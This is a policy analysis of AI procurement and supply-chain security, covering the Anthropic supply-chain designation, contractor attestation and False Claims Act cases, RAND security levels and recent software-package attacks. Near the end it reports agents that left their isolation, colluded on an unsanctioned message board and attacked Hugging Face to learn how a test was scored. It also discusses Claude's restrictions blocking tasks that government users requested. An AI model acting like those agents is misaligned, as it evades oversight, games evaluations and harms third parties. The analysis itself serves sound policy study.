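The agency also has to identify the base model. It can't do so from the API, and asking the model who made it yields poor evidence because fine-tuning can change the answer. A lineage test would need the vendor's weights, so the simplest method is to require the vendor to name the base model in the contract or in an SBOM for AI.

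An honest vendor may not know where its model came from. Developers often fine-tune models that someone else has already fine-tuned, so a model with an American name may derive from a Chinese one. A reasonable inquiry might turn up only the name on the download page. To be certain, the vendor would need to trace the model through every earlier version to the one that was originally trained.

In March 2026, press reports revealed that Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, had built a new coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. Cursor hadn't mentioned Kimi when it launched the model and confirmed the connection after a user noticed it. Building on Kimi wasn't in itself improper, but an agency shouldn't rely on users to discover what a vendor's model is built on.

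### The designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, the Defense Department used supply-chain powers against Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

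In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the Department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

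The Department relied on two statutes. The first, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of FASCSA and lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's contracts and subcontracts. It doesn't require a council recommendation like the one behind the DeepSeek order. The second, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the Department's national security systems.

The government argued that it couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. He also wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas.

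Anthropic replied that the exclusion was arbitrary, went beyond the Department's authority and violated the Constitution. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, and that there was no evidence of hostility or bad motive on Anthropic's part.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the two designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other, made under FASCSA, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. It rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the Department had acted on Anthropic's refusal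 of a contract term, not on its support for AI regulation.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings favoring the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

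### Laws written for saboteurs

Both statutes define supply chain risk mainly in terms of sabotage, but the wording differs:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extracting data, or other manipulation |
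| Systems | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Required first | A joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency head can delay in an emergency |

Under either statute, the official must also find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

"An adversary" suggests a hostile government or someone working for one, while "any person," as the D.C. Circuit reads it, can include an American supplier that openly disagrees with its customer. That reading depends largely on the catch-all about manipulating a product, because Anthropic announced its restrictions and put them in its contract, whereas a saboteur would hide them.

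The case for the broad reading is that a commander whose software refuses an order has the same problem whether the cause is a Chinese backdoor or the supplier's policy. The supplier may also be able to change a model after the sale. The case against it is that an agency that knows about a restriction can buy something else without using a national security power. A designation also stops other contractors from using the product in their work for the Department. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

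That uncertainty extends beyond the military, since section 4713 gives the power to agency heads generally. The example vendor's base model may refuse some requests because of how its original developer trained it. If the ruling stands, the civilian agency could try to treat those refusals as a supply chain risk, though it would still have to show that national security required excluding the vendor. A complete SBOM and a signed record of the model's origin wouldn't help the vendor much, because the dispute would be about which requests the model refuses.

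An agency could address refusals in the contract instead. GSA's March draft prohibited AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies, though it didn't require anyone to retrain a model. Suppliers would at least have known the condition before they bid. Hegseth also first asked for a contract term, but the Department was already using Claude by then.

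## Are companies' security statements accurate, and what happens if they are false?

Most of the rules described so far depend on what suppliers say about themselves. CISA doesn't publish the attestation forms it holds, so outsiders can't compare them with the signers' practices. The closest available test comes from defense contractors, which score their own cybersecurity. Government assessors sometimes check those scores.

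### How contractors' scores hold up

Contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information for the Defense Department must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Each contractor starts with 110 points, subtracts points for every requirement it hasn't met, and reports the total. The lowest possible score is -203. The department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rates confidence in these scores as "Low" because contractors assess themselves.

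LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, reported a perfect security score of 110 in October 2021. In February 2024 government assessors gave it -170, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). Some of its practices may have lapsed in between, but that is unlikely to explain a 280-point difference. Another contractor, MORSECORP, had reported 104 when a consultant scored it at -142, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). The company left the old score in place for nearly a year. It then reported 57, three months after the Justice Department subpoenaed it, according to JD Supra.

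Both companies are known because the government took action against them, so they are probably not typical. Broader evidence comes from John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which employs the assessors. He told a panel that only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over the last few years were compliant. PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*, which summarizes the panel, doesn't give the number of companies or explain how the agency chose them. A noncompliant company may also have described its security accurately, for example by reporting a score of 60 and then getting 60 from the assessors.

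Auditors have found similar weaknesses. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) draws on five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. In four of the five audits, some contractors didn't enforce multi-factor authentication or strong passwords. In four, some were slow to find or fix vulnerabilities. Defense officials had no process for checking whether contractors complied. The auditors tested selected requirements and didn't compare the results with reported scores, so their work shows that unmet promises were common among these contractors but not how inaccurate any score was. One audit, from June 2020, concerned the Department's AI data and technology and covered only two contractors.

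Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, list the ten requirements that government assessors most often found unmet. Multi-factor authentication is second, correcting flaws third and scanning for vulnerabilities fifth, and companies that sign CISA's attestation form make promises about all three. The most common failure is using encryption that hasn't passed a government-approved test, so a company could encrypt everything and still fail this requirement.

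Contractors have become less sure of their scores. MeriTalk (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors. Among those that had given the government a score, the share who were very or extremely confident in its accuracy fell from 89% in 2025 to 65% in 2026. The average score rose from 33 to 51 out of 110 over the same year, still low enough to suggest that many contractors admit to gaps. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, commissioned the survey, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026).

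One reason may be that people who fill in self-assessments are often judging their own work. The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits private assessors for the Defense Department, told the Department that its self-assessments had "lacked the necessary rigor". It said security staff have a conflict of interest because company leaders may blame them for any gap they report. The Cyber AB has an obvious stake in outside assessment, but its explanation is plausible, and it applies equally to an engineer who tells a chief executive that the attestation form is safe to sign.

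It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI vendors. Many defense suppliers are machine shops or logistics firms with few technical staff, whereas an AI company should understand basic controls such as multi-factor authentication. On the other hand, an AI vendor's systems change faster, so its statements go out of date sooner. The defense requirements cover how a company protects government information on its network, while CISA's form covers how it develops software. Defense contractors also report a precise score that an assessor can contradict, whereas a promise to take "reasonable steps" is less likely to be false and harder to disprove if it is.

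### Which laws apply

The federal false statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the signer knew the statement was false, which is difficult when a chief executive relied on engineers' assurances and signed "to the best of my knowledge".

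Companies have more reason to worry about the False Claims Act, a civil law from the 1860s against fraudulent contractors. A company breaks it by knowingly submitting a false claim for payment. Even an invoice for work the company really did can be a false claim if the company hid that it was violating an important requirement of the contract.

"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company itself believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed. This limits the protection that vague wording gives. If the example vendor's engineers had written in an email that they could easily keep better provenance records, the vendor would have trouble arguing that its poor records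 were the best "feasible", even if a lawyer could later build a respectable case for that reading.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay, a standard the Supreme Court called "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If an agency pays in full despite actually knowing that a company isn't meeting a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. A vendor that openly lists its gaps is therefore much safer than one that hides them. A defendant can also point to an agency's own carelessness. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation kept using critical software without the required forms, and a later DoD Office of Inspector General review found that defense officials didn't consistently collect self-attestations either.

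A company that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim of up to $27,018 (as of 2023). The loss is hard to calculate when the company delivered a working service with poor security, and most companies settle for less than the maximum. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, double the $253,572 listed as restitution in the settlement. Its two Navy contracts had brought in only about $682,000.

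Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files a sealed complaint, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take part. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower gets between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Our Successes*. MORSECORP's head of security brought the case against the company and received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

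### Recent settlements

The Justice Department launched an initiative in October 2021 to use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. These are some of the settlements since the start of 2025:

| Company | Announced | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Didn't meet security requirements or promptly correct its score |
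| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used an internal development system without required controls on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities while claiming to follow security standards |
| Aero Turbine and its private equity owner | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Didn't meet requirements in an Air Force contract |
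| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a lab without antivirus software and reported a score for a network that didn't exist |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Reported a perfect score without the required controls |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Didn't meet requirements on one network from 2020 to 2023 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Stored sensitive data with a cloud company without proper safeguards, and lacked security plans |
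| Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries | November 2026 | $5 million | Didn't meet requirements in contracts with NASA and three departments |

Settlements leave the allegations unproven. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, there has been no determination of LOGZONE's liability. ILC's parent company settled without admitting liability, according to Starks (2026) in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. The Johnson Controls figure comes from Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*, a compliance company's summary of the government's announcement.

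The whistleblowers were mostly people whose jobs let them see the problem. At ILC, the whistleblower was the former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. At Raytheon, it was a former director of engineering, and at Georgia Tech, it was two members of the cybersecurity team. A former Honeywell employee will receive $375,823, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). The LOGZONE case instead began with the government's own assessment.

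The government doesn't need to show that anyone broke in. JD Supra's account of the MORSECORP case mentions no sign that attackers had obtained protected information. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment.

None of the nine cases in the table concerns an AI product or CISA's attestation form. Illumina is probably the closest comparison for an AI vendor, because the allegations were about the security of a product it sold and how the company designed it. The others mostly concern the networks where contractors kept government data.

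### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud over what the company had said about its security. In a "Security Statement" on its website, SolarWinds had told customers that it enforced strong passwords, limited employees' access to what they needed, and followed a secure development process. The SEC alleged that internal messages and presentations described much weaker practices, including the password "solarwinds123".

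In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC's fraud claim over SolarWinds' Security Statement go ahead, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company misrepresented its passwords and access controls. He dismissed most of the other claims. He held that the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases were too general for investors to rely on, and that the SEC hadn't shown that SolarWinds misled investors when it disclosed the attack. He also rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity violated rules on internal accounting controls.

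The SEC dropped what was left of the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again. No court ever decided whether the Security Statement was false, so the July 2024 ruling covers only what the SEC could try to prove. Still, the ruling makes it fairly clear that a company can face a fraud trial over a specific statement about passwords, but probably not over a general one about taking security seriously.

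### When does honesty pay?

Suppose the example vendor hasn't set up multi-factor authentication on the machines that hold its weights, and fixing this would cost $150,000. The agency wants a signed form. The vendor can fix the problem and sign truthfully, or sign anyway and hope nobody finds out. If it gets caught, assume it has to pay three-quarters of the contract's value, roughly the share LOGZONE paid. The other numbers here are illustrative.

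Honesty is cheaper when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the payout, is more than the cost of the fix:

| Contract value | Payout if caught | Chance of detection at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $75,000 | Never |
| $1 million | $750,000 | Above 20% |
| $10 million | $7.5 million | Above 2% |

The fix costs the same for any contract, but the payout grows with the contract's value, so the law deters large suppliers more than small ones. A court could change the result for the smallest contract by adding penalties for each invoice. If legal fees and lost business added another $750,000 to the million-dollar case, honesty would be cheaper whenever the chance of being caught was above 10%.

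Nobody knows the chance of detection, but it is probably low on average. MORSECORP's settlement was only the ninth under the 2021 initiative, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Most of them may have reported nothing false, and some cases are still under seal. But if even 10,000 had overstated their security, nine settlements would mean that only about one in 1,100 of those had settled. At that rate, a company that cared only about money would lie even on the $10 million contract.

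The average is misleading, though, because some lies are much riskier than others. If the example vendor's security chief has asked for multi-factor authentication in writing and management has refused, at least one person can prove that the company knew. An 18.5% share of a $750,000 settlement would be worth almost $139,000 to that person. The chief executive could also face prison under the false statements law, a risk that is hard to express in dollars.

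The vendor could also disclose the gap and promise to close it. It might lose the sale, but it would face little risk under the False Claims Act. Companies that come forward late can also benefit. The Justice Department gave Aero Turbine and its owner credit for cooperating after they reported their own violations, according to its *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

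### A breach the company hasn't found

This calculation applies only to problems the vendor knows about. If an intruder has been on the vendor's training machines for months without anyone noticing, the chief executive can sign the form in good faith, and the threat of triple damages won't affect that decision.

SolarWinds was in this position in early 2020, while SUNSPOT was running on its build server. The surviving claim in the SEC's case concerned weaknesses the company allegedly knew about, not its failure to notice the attack. For the same reason, the example vendor probably wouldn't be liable for an undetected backdoor in its base model unless it had claimed to have run checks that it hadn't.

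The law does give companies some reason to look for problems, because deliberate ignorance and recklessness count as knowledge. A vendor that canceled its security scans to avoid seeing the results would risk liability. But a vendor that runs ordinary scans and finds nothing is neither reckless nor deliberately ignorant, even if a more expensive search would have found the intruder. A more thorough search can also create liability, as it did for MORSECORP, partly because of what the company did after receiving its consultant's score. MORSECORP should have reported the lower score at once, but a cautious lawyer might conclude instead that it shouldn't have asked for a score.

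### Do executives fix problems or hire lawyers?

Supporters of attestation hope that executives who have to sign a statement will first ask whether it is true, and fix any problems that make it false. ILC Dover's new owner, Ingersoll Rand, seems to have done something like this. It says it learned of the problem after buying ILC in June 2024 and that ILC was in compliance by October. If so, ILC could apparently have fixed within months what it had allegedly neglected since 2018.

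But ILC's earlier managers had the same legal duties and a director of cybersecurity, who later became the whistleblower. The complaint against MORSECORP similarly alleges that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. If the allegations are true, executives in both cases had the information they needed, and a change of owner or a lawsuit did more to prompt action than the duty to comply had.

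The opposing view is that liability mainly leads companies to word their statements more carefully, not to improve their security. Suppliers lobbied for the attestation form's softer phrases, and the SolarWinds ruling gives companies a reason to avoid specific public claims. This view seems right about broad promises, such as maintaining trusted supply chains, because a company can nominally meet them without changing anything. It is less convincing for a promise such as multi-factor authentication, which is somewhat hard to hedge, can be checked by any employee who logs in, and may cost less to fulfill than to argue about. Requiring signatures probably helps most with inexpensive, well-defined practices that employees can observe, so an agency that wants honest answers from an AI vendor should ask about those as specifically as it can.

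### Does an optional form carry less risk?

Since January 2026, agencies have not had to ask for the attestation form. The false statements law applies to a signed form whether or not the government required it, and a supplier that wins a contract with a false form can still face a False Claims Act case.

Materiality is less certain. A defendant could argue that a form most agencies can do without can't have mattered much to the decision to pay. The answer may depend on how the agency treated the form. If it chose to require the form in the contract, rejected suppliers that wouldn't sign and followed up on gaps, that would be good evidence that the form mattered, perhaps better than when every agency was collecting forms because OMB had told it to. If it accepted the form as a courtesy and never read it, the case would be weak. The Court held in *Escobar* that calling something a condition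 of payment doesn't settle whether it is material, which supports looking at the agency's conduct.

The larger effect is probably that companies make fewer statements. A supplier that never signs anything about its build environment can't have lied about it, but it is still bound by the rest of its contracts.

Forms signed before the change also still matter, because the signatures had no expiry date. OMB's memo leaves unclear whether the promises in them still apply, and the government generally has at least six years to bring a False Claims Act case. A vendor that signed in 2024 and whose security practices have since worsened would be wise to tell the agencies that still hold its form.

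## Would these requirements stop a state-backed attacker?

The federal requirements would probably close some of the easier ways into a company, but they would be unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service that was determined to get in. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more honest about the weaknesses it knows of, but an intelligence service looks for ones the company hasn't found and tries to stay hidden afterward.

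### What a state-backed attacker can do

Most criminals want a quick return and move on when a target is difficult, but an intelligence service can wait for years. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups persist for years before anyone discovers them.

An intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an employee, help one of its own people get hired, or buy the supplier. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to dozens of countries' classified information for decades. A ban on equipment from hostile powers would not have kept those countries from buying the machines, because the company was Swiss.

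State-backed attackers also have a supply of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker hasn't yet found or fixed. A scanner that checks a product against lists of known flaws won't find them. Criminals use zero-days too, but a state can stockpile them and use each one against many targets. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. Once a state has it, reusing it costs very little, although each use carries some risk that defenders will notice the flaw and fix it.

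A well-defended target may have a poorly defended supplier. Attackers based in China got into the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of security-clearance records.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for companies that need to keep a model's weights secret. It based them on a list of 38 ways to steal weights and on interviews with more than 30 experts. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. Several of the standards that appear in federal requirements also appear in RAND's lists:

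| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Familiar measures that first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Compliance with the SSDF; a program for outsiders to report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An inventory of software; NIST SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | SLSA level 3 for all software used; FedRAMP's "High" standard |
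| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Strict limits on who may supply software and hardware |

The SSDF is one item on the list for SL2, and companies that sign the attestation form promise to follow only some of its practices. A company that kept every promise on the form could still be two levels below what RAND considers necessary against ordinary operations by a leading state group. RAND estimates that the top countries can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year. SL2 also isn't designed to stop insiders.

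RAND doesn't intend the levels as a compliance standard, and the higher levels are less certain. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. But some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the best state operations. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

A non-profit task force is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and several years to work. The draft would put the most valuable models on a network with no outside connections, inside buildings constructed to the government's standards for secret work. It covers tampering as well as theft, and treats outside training data as a supply-chain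 risk, though the task force concedes that nobody can yet reliably detect harmful data from a sophisticated attacker.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also extends RAND's own scale, proposing five levels for protecting know-how about building models. This know-how is harder to secure than a weights file because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

Leading AI companies are probably well above the security level that the attestation form requires. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which would still not be enough to stop a capable state. IAPS's *After Mythos* also says that most are vulnerable to highly capable states, and to some criminals. A small company like the example vendor may be less secure, and a federal minimum matters most for suppliers of this kind.

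### XZ Utils

The clearest public example of a patient attack is the one on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it alone. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless contribution in October 2021 and then more that were useful.

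In 2022 other unknown accounts began complaining to Collin about slow progress and urging a change of maintainer. They were probably fake, since their email addresses appeared nowhere else. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems, but the accounts kept pressing him. By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 was publishing the releases.

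In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data, which reviewers expected to be unreadable. Jia Tan included the script that activated it in the released package but not in the public source code. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ, so the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those machines without logging in.

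Jia Tan then lobbied Linux distributors to adopt the new version, and early test releases of Debian and Fedora included it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, stopped the attack almost by accident 34 days after the new version came out. Just Security's *Software Backdoor is a Wakeup Call for Cybersecurity* explains that Freund was puzzled because logging in took about half a second longer than usual.

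Nobody seems to have established publicly who Jia Tan was, but many people reasonably suspect a government because the operation was so patient and careful.

No company would have signed an attestation for XZ, because it is free open-source software. A company that used XZ in a product could have kept its good-faith promise about components by scanning XZ for known flaws, but the scan would have found nothing. Good provenance records would have correctly shown that the release came from an authorized maintainer. Comparing the released package with the public source code could have revealed the extra script, but the form does not commit companies to doing this. Even if a reviewer had made the comparison, they might have ignored the difference, because packages often contain a few legitimate extra files.

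Just Security doubts that an SBOM requirement alone would have detected the backdoor. Schneier argues in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that an SBOM would at least let owners find out whether they were exposed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA staff concluded that companies relying on open-source software should support its maintainers with money or developers' time. Such support might have helped Collin more than any of the federal requirements, none of which includes it.

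### The theft of Microsoft email

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email in Microsoft's cloud. It had obtained a cryptographic key that let it forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024) reports that the attack affected 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and CIO Dive reports that the group stole about 60,000 State Department emails. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, attributed the attack to China.

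The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and blamed "the cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and an inadequate security culture (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). This is the best evidence here for basic practices, since a capable state group got what it wanted partly because the supplier had been careless.

Attestation might have helped if preparing to sign had led an executive to ask how the company protected its most important keys. But CISA's form covers the environments where a company develops software, and this key belonged to a live login system, so the question might never have come up. An SBOM would have listed the software's components, but none of them seems to have been the problem.

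ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* notes that the State Department detected the suspicious activity on June 15. A customer that can see records of activity in its own accounts can therefore sometimes notice an intrusion that its supplier has missed. Similar records could help the agency that buys the example vendor's service, but they wouldn't show an intruder copying files on the vendor's servers.

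### Tampered packages in 2026

Attackers reached several AI companies in 2026 through the ready-made packages that programmers use. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces one campaign to a March 19 compromise of Trivy, the SBOM tool and vulnerability scanner. Five days later, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models. LiteLLM's maintainer confirmed that the breach came through a Trivy scan in the project's automated build process, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*.

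The malicious versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and secret keys. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, puts the number of affected organizations at more than 2,500.

Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI models, was among them. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Meta was also a customer, and the weak point was three levels up its supply chain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the attack had exposed information about how leading developers train their models.

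The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributes the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP and doesn't link the group to any government. Evidently, states are no longer the only ones who can attack a supplier's supplier. The attackers got in through a security scanner, which is uncomfortable because companies promise in the attestation form to run automated scans.

A week after the LiteLLM attack, attackers tampered with Axios, a package that programs use to send requests over the internet and that has more than 100 million downloads a week. They had tricked its lead maintainer with a fake video call, according to CPO Magazine. They introduced the malicious code over a period of 2 hours and 59 minutes on March 31, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026).

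Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea whose main aim is money. Security Affairs' *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069* quotes Google's reasons, which include the use of an updated version of the group's earlier malware. Microsoft has reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI was one of the companies that downloaded the bad version. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this version ran in an automated process with access to the certificate for signing OpenAI's Mac apps. With that certificate, an attacker could have made malicious programs look like genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI thinks the malware probably didn't obtain the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It found no sign that anyone had altered its software.

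The company blamed a misconfiguration. Its process used a label that could point to different code over time, instead of one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside company's scanner detected the malicious Axios within about six minutes, so a rule to wait 24 hours before installing new packages would have blocked it. The same rule would not have stopped XZ, where the malicious version was public for almost five weeks.

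OpenAI then began adding such controls, but attackers got in again in May through TanStack, another set of open-source packages. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), two employees' devices hadn't yet received the settings that would have blocked the download. The attackers stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, and some of those repositories also held signing certificates. OpenAI found no misuse of the credentials and doesn't attribute the attack to a government.

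A company partway through such a rollout could probably sign the attestation form truthfully, but the attackers needed only the devices the rollout hadn't reached.

### What each requirement would have changed

The table gives the most likely effect of each requirement if it had been in place and the supplier had followed it honestly.

| Incident | Attestation | SBOM | Equipment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
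| XZ Utils, 2024 | None | Would have shortened the search for affected products | None |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Might have prevented it | None | None |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Probably none | Would have shortened the search for affected products | None |
| Axios at OpenAI, 2026 | Probably none | Very little | None |
| TanStack at OpenAI, 2026 | Probably none | Very little | None |

None of the three requirements would have detected an attack in progress. SBOMs would have helped most. XZ and LiteLLM were both packages inside other products, so a buyer with good SBOMs could have quickly found which of its products were exposed. But LiteLLM's malicious code stole credentials as soon as it ran, so a faster search would mainly have sped up the cleanup. An SBOM would have helped less with Axios at OpenAI, because the package ran in a signing process and an SBOM usually lists only what a company ships.

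The equipment column is empty because no public account of these attacks involves the banned companies' equipment. The bans target spying through a manufacturer's own equipment, so these five cases provide little evidence about how well the bans prevent it, though they do show that attackers have plenty of alternatives.

All five cases also became public, which makes them a biased sample. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those undisclosed attacks are presumably at least as hard to stop.

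### Ways in that didn't need a government

Three other incidents in 2026 apparently involved no foreign government. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring the test. An intruder with a different aim might have tried to replace model files on Hugging Face. The example vendor could detect a replacement if the original developer had signed the model, but the vendor's own attestation would not make Hugging Face more secure.

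In October, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. An attestation that a company develops software securely could have remained true during this breach, because the attestation form doesn't cover payroll or customer account systems. An intelligence service could still use data from such systems to work out which employees have access to the weights and which might need money.

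In the third incident, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. But RAND warns in its July report that some valuable know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The attestation form has no clause on vetting or monitoring staff, while RAND's scale includes an insider-threat program at SL3 and above.

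### Theft and tampering

A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, so defenders can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. If hardware capped that rate at one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which would give monitoring a reasonable chance of catching the theft. RAND includes limits of this kind at SL4, but CISA's form doesn't mention them.

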